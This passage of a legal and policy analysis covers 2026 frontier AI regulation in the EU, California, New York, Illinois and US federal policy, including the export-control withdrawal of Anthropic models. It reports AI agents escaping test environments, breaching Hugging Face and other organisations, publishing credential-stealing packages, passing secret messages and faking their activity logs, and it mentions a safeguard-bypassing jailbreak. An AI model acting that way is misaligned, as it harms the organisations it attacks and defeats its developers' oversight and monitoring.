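The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the most significant change for most businesses is a delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendments did not change the 10²⁵ presumption or the 3% maximum fine.

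The main change for companies that make frontier models is in how products built around those models are supervised. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of an AI system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions such as systems used in law enforcement. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the office can now inspect premises, make companies' commitments legally binding and impose periodic penalties. Under the new *Article 75c*, those penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance.

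These additions partly answer Sexton's objection that rules written for models do not cover the agents that companies build from them. But the new penalties enforce the Act's rules for systems, and a company that fails to assess a model's systemic risks still faces the older fine under Article 101. The amending law also calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which it will need to use these powers well.

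### The breaches of summer 2026

The first test of the new powers came from security incidents during the companies' own model evaluations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. LawAI says the test was an internal evaluation of hacking ability and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

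Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, lists their subjects as security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot leave.

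Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin writes that both had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Now that the requests are formal, the Commission can fine either company for an incomplete or misleading reply.

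On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

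Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine. It would not give the Commission new investigative powers, since the Commission can already demand information and evaluate models.

The timing may make it harder for the Commission to fine OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The duties already applied in July, but OpenAI could argue that the EU may not impose a penalty that was unavailable at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if a failure to assess or reduce risks continued past 2 August, or if OpenAI gave a misleading answer to the Commission's October questions.

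### The research exemption

A more basic dispute is whether the Act applies to these tests at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that a company does before placing a model on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for such work from the definition of a general-purpose model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Both breaches happened during tests, and Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore consider them outside the Act's scope.

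The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The same article requires developers to carry out adversarial testing, and it would be strange for legislators to require tests of dangerous abilities but let companies run them carelessly. The duty to notify also starts as soon as a company knows that a model will qualify, which can be well before release. LawAI cites authors who hold that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait until launch. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

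The exemption in Article 2(8) does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test into another company's servers is in the real world, but its escape hardly fits that definition, so the exemption may still apply.

Models that a company never intends to release are the hardest case. According to LawAI, an internal OpenAI model that was "not intended for public release" was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission treats some internal use as equivalent to placing a model on the market. Its *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives as examples internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, and those that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 exempts other purely internal uses, but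 not for models with systemic risk.

A model used only for research before release does not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, so it cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The recital seems to settle the matter in the Commission's favour, but it cannot override the article.

LawAI sees a way around this problem because agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that if a released model's involvement brings the incident under the Act, OpenAI's report had to cover every model that played a significant part, including the internal one.

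This is a good argument, but only about one incident. The Commission has the better case where a company has released a model or is preparing to release it, because the Act plainly attaches duties to such models before launch. If only internal research models had taken part in the incident, the wording of Articles 2 and 3 would favour the company. This gap matters because developers may run their most capable models internally for months before releasing anything comparable.

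### The definition of a serious incident

Even if the Act covers a model, its developer may not have to report that the model attacked someone. Article 55 requires reports of "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems. According to LawAI, this mismatch arose because legislators originally wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

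An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI considers harm to property the only plausible category for the Hugging Face breach. But "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged no hardware. On a literal reading, several hundred AI agents could therefore break into another company's systems without their developer having a duty to tell the AI Office.

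The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents, and mention cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The code of practice requires signatories to report when their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither text explicitly states that it covers both attacks by a model and attacks on one. LawAI argues that both texts cover both kinds of attack, because a model that copies its own weights out commits the breach itself, and because the code lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess.

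LawAI's argument from purpose is persuasive. Incident reporting is meant to alert the regulator to dangers that only the developer can see, and a definition that leaves out most cyberattacks defeats that aim. The EU's Court of Justice also routinely looks beyond a provision's wording to its objectives and context. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts. A company facing a fine for failing to report could reasonably object that the Commission was punishing it under a definition that the legislators never enacted.

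OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby programming language software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty about the reporting duty may partly explain the difference.

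LawAI wants the AI Office to amend its guidelines to clearly cover attacks by models and near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It would also extend the reporting duty to other dangers in the code, such as CBRN risk and loss of control, and to purely internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it doubts that the current Act supports including internal models. It also proposes leniency for companies that report everything, modelled on aviation, where people who report safety incidents receive some protection from sanctions. Under the code, submitting a report already does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could make most of these changes through guidance, but only legislators can change the definition itself, and they did not do so when they amended the Act in July 2026.

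## Frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois

Like the EU, California had an incident-reporting rule when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and the state's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, had been in force since 1 January. State officials concluded that the attack did not have to be reported under that law either. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, so these three statutes are the main binding American rules written for frontier models. The president and some members of Congress want to displace them.

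### Whom SB 53 covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have made developers determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch". Newsom objected in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

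SB 53 covers only the largest models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large frontier developers.

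Legislators narrowed the bill as it advanced. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they raised the revenue threshold above $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, and the Legislature must pass a new law to adopt them.

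California therefore has no quick way to cover a capable model trained with less computation than the threshold, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model. A company with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer once it has trained a single model above the threshold, but the duties for each frontier model do not apply to its models below the threshold.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

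SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
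- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These dangers are in the operative text of the California law, whereas the EU AI Act leaves them to a recital and a voluntary code. The California text also makes it easier for a company to tell what it has to assess. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, so the enacted version is broader on this point.

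SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may not cover a model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid, because its cyberattack clause covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The EU code's category of cyber offence has no such limit. SB 53 also excludes information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer need not treat a model as a catastrophic risk for repeating the contents of a chemistry textbook. That exception is reasonable, but a model can make scattered public facts much more useful by assembling them and correcting a user's mistakes, and the law is unclear on how to treat that kind of help.

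### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, what it does to reduce the risk, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

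California's law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law explicitly mentions models that are never released, whereas the EU's research exemption makes it uncertain how EU rules apply to such models.

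Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer in another team who finds a hidden danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower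 law.

That gap matters because the state has few other ways to learn what happens inside a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 sets no safety standard for the framework, so each company chooses its own tests, danger levels and safeguards. According to the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company violates the law if it breaks the commitments in its framework or makes materially misleading statements about them.

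Before 2026, a developer could publish a safety policy and quietly ignore it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But a company can still remove an inconvenient safeguard from its framework, publish a justification and comply with the weaker version. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as certain dangers approached. SB 53 would not have prevented this, and because companies can be fined for breaking their promises, it gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer ones.

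The first public allegation of a breach depended on vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had launched the model without them.

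OpenAI denied the breach and said it was confident it complied with the law. It said its framework required those safeguards only for a model that had both high hacking ability and the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous. Abbott and colleagues observed that vague rules favour those they govern unless a court or agency interprets them, and here OpenAI had also written the framework itself. A court could reject OpenAI's reading, but only if someone brought a case, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines.

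### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

SB 53's short list of critical safety incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if either causes death or bodily injury. When the bill was before the Legislature, Senator Scott Wiener's office gave "loss of model control" as an example of what companies would have to report, without mentioning that someone must be hurt.

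Nobody was hurt in the attack at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said at an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson quoted by Mission Local added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading may be too generous to the company. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and KQED also writes that the models "were not told to leave the building". Mission Local describes an investigation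 by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks like deception against the developer in a test that was not designed to elicit it.

The emergency office would have a better argument on the other condition, since the law does not say how much evidence is needed to show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Even so, several hundred agents coordinating an attack on another company while concealing their activity seems likely to meet it. The state could have asked for a report under this condition without any change in the law, but unfortunately the public statements focused on the threshold of harm.

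The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. In August, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

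### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, while his office continued to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. As of early December, Bonta had announced no fine under SB 53.

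The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

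OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). For the independent report, however, Mission Local writes that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, and that they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded.

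The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). It contains no compute threshold and no minimum number of deaths. Bonta is asking for civil penalties, an order that OpenAI change its practices, and the surrender of profits from the conduct, whereas the remedy in SB 53 itself is a fine. Using such a general law creates uncertainty, because Bonta has to persuade a judge that careless testing of AI models is unfair or a public nuisance, and AI companies could not have looked up beforehand exactly what either law required of them.

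SB 53 may still matter to this case or a later one. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets the attorney general base claims on violations of other statutes. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of its published framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53.

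Private groups cannot sue under SB 53, so some have also turned to California's older Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups worried mainly about future catastrophes.

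### New York's shorter deadline and new office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act closely follows California's law, drops the ban on release, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

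New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. An authority that hears of an escaped agent on the third day has some chance of warning other targets. But the deadline applies only to reportable incidents, and New York's amended definitions largely match California's, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could raise the same doubts about whether it must be reported in New York.

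New York's more important addition is probably an office within its Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers, publish yearly reports and write rules. California's Legislature removed the comparable power from its bill. The New York office could use rules to clarify what companies must disclose, or how they should interpret the reporting duty, without a new statute, but it cannot restore the ban on release that legislators removed.

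### Outside audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July, but Capitol News Illinois reported that he signed it on Monday, which was the 6th. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

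The main addition in Illinois is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the act applies from January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the framework requirements also start then.

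An auditor can inspect a developer before anything goes wrong and check, for instance, whether it ran the tests its framework describes. This partly answers Americans for Responsible Innovation's objection to SB 53. But a developer whose framework requires little can pass the audit without being safe. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, so the audit's value depends heavily on how strictly Illinois interprets "independent".

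Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a clause that reserves the regulation of AI to the state. The clause keeps cities from regulating AI, much as the federal government wants to keep states from doing so.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
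| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

These penalties are small for companies of this size, and unlike the EU's fines, they do not grow with revenue. None of the three laws requires a licence or sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

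### What the president can do about state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI. Preempting state law, or displacing it with federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. The order therefore cannot repeal SB 53, and companies must still comply with that law.

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for unconstitutionally regulating commerce between states. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and to make some federal broadband money conditional on states not having them. It also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. A court could strike down SB 53 after a Justice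 Department challenge, but only under the Constitution or an existing federal statute, because the order creates no new law for judges to apply.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). This is right about a president acting alone but less certain for agencies, because a valid federal regulation can displace state law. The agency would have to show that Congress had given it power over the subject, and Congress has passed no general AI law that could provide that power.

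### The federal bills

Congress can preempt state laws if enough members support doing so, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 proposals offer federal rules in exchange for preemption.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into statute. The 269-page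 draft calls for audits of leading developers twice a year, more often than Illinois does.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected to its freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

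A Senate draft reported in September would go further, both in regulating AI companies and in overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negotiators wanted to give the companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. By early December, Congress had enacted neither draft, nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill from that year. The federal scheme in operation is Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026, which does not displace state law.

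### The case for and against one federal standard

Developers do not build a separate model for each state, but they must meet different deadlines, report to different offices and, from 2028, pay for an audit that one state requires. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, which each new law could add to. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, still told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that it is better to regulate AI at the federal level.

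There is also a democratic argument that California's legislators in effect set policy for people elsewhere who cannot vote them out, because few large developers can realistically avoid the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements SB 53 will have consequences across the country and abroad.

Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has not yet produced the standard meant to replace the state laws. When he signed the Illinois act, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. If Congress froze state laws first and its own rules arrived late, or an understaffed regulator had to enforce them, companies would face fewer duties while models are improving quickly.

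The objection that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois all base their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three laws together are already "essentially a national framework". A developer that follows the strictest of the three on each point will mostly comply with the others.

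A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would cancel Illinois's audits and New York's rule-making, leaving the country with a reporting duty that did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Senate draft, as reported, would be a better trade-off for safety, because no state can now block a model under its frontier AI law. Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states add to it, as it has done in some environmental laws, though developers would still face some of the inconsistency they complain about.

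SB 53 offers a modest way to reduce duplication. It allows the state's emergency office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. Because the provision includes guidance documents, a non-binding federal reporting standard could become enforceable in California against any developer that chose to use it.

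## The 2026 US voluntary framework and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

No federal statute written for frontier AI lets the US government block a model. Even so, in June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back most of its own launch. At the start of that month, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. These events had different legal bases, though commentators often treat them as one policy. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under a 2018 export-control law, while OpenAI agreed to a request for which officials publicly cited no law.

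### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It uses the term "covered frontier model" without defining it. Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what result makes a model covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

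The benchmark measures ability directly, unlike a compute threshold, but it is classified, so developers cannot run it themselves. They have to ask the government whether their models are covered, and agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer can use it to find out whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

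The 30 days come before the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, an example given by the Congressional Research Service. Many news reports misread the period as a review before public release, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, no condition for releasing it more widely, and no step at which an official approves a public launch. A developer could give the government its 30 days and then keep the model from the public for months, or permanently.

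An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May over concerns that it would hinder American companies competing with China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for developers that do not join. Arnold & Porter notes that it also does not mention informal consequences, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining. The order names no statute as the basis for the framework, and Just Security argues that without one, the courts would have immediately stopped a compulsory scheme.

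The order therefore binds the agencies that had to build the system but does not bind any company. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls it "a textbook example of soft law". The order is weaker in this respect than the 2023 order, which led to compulsory reports.

### Risks and models the order leaves out

The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that evaded human control, would be covered only if it also did well enough on the cyber tests. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use model includes both dangers, as does California's statute.

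This focus reflects the order's origin. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of the other provisions also concern cyber defence. One led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July in which agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

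*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the president, recommends similar benchmarks for biological weapons and other dangers once models' abilities in those areas are "sufficiently advanced". But agencies that write the tests only after such an ability appears will miss the first model that has it.

The institute's main concern is models that companies use internally before announcing them. It estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public models. The order lets developers consult the government about models "under development", but the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release. It would not have applied to the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, because that model was not intended for public release. The institute proposes extending the framework to internal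 models, or requiring companies either to give agencies access to them or to report regularly on what they can do.

### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

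The administration's account comes largely from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, the company refused. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use the models, according to the leaked text of the letter quoted by the America First Policy Institute.

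Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

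Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the government has not published its evidence or criteria. Jailbreaking a model that is unusually capable at hacking is more concerning than jailbreaking a weaker one in the same way, since someone who refines the jailbreak might reach abilities the weaker model lacks. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and it was already in a feud with Anthropic. In February, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found that designation unconstitutional. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

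### Whether export-control law covers the use of a model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations authorize these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has fairly regularly sent them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. Rozenshtein writes that it was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

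Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although its order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

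The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet involves an export. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law covered it.

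Commerce could reply that access may eventually give away much of the technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on an American model's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers.

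Commerce therefore had a much stronger case for keeping foreign employees away from the weights than for cutting off ordinary users, though the cutoff had by far the larger effect.

### The court challenge that ended without a ruling

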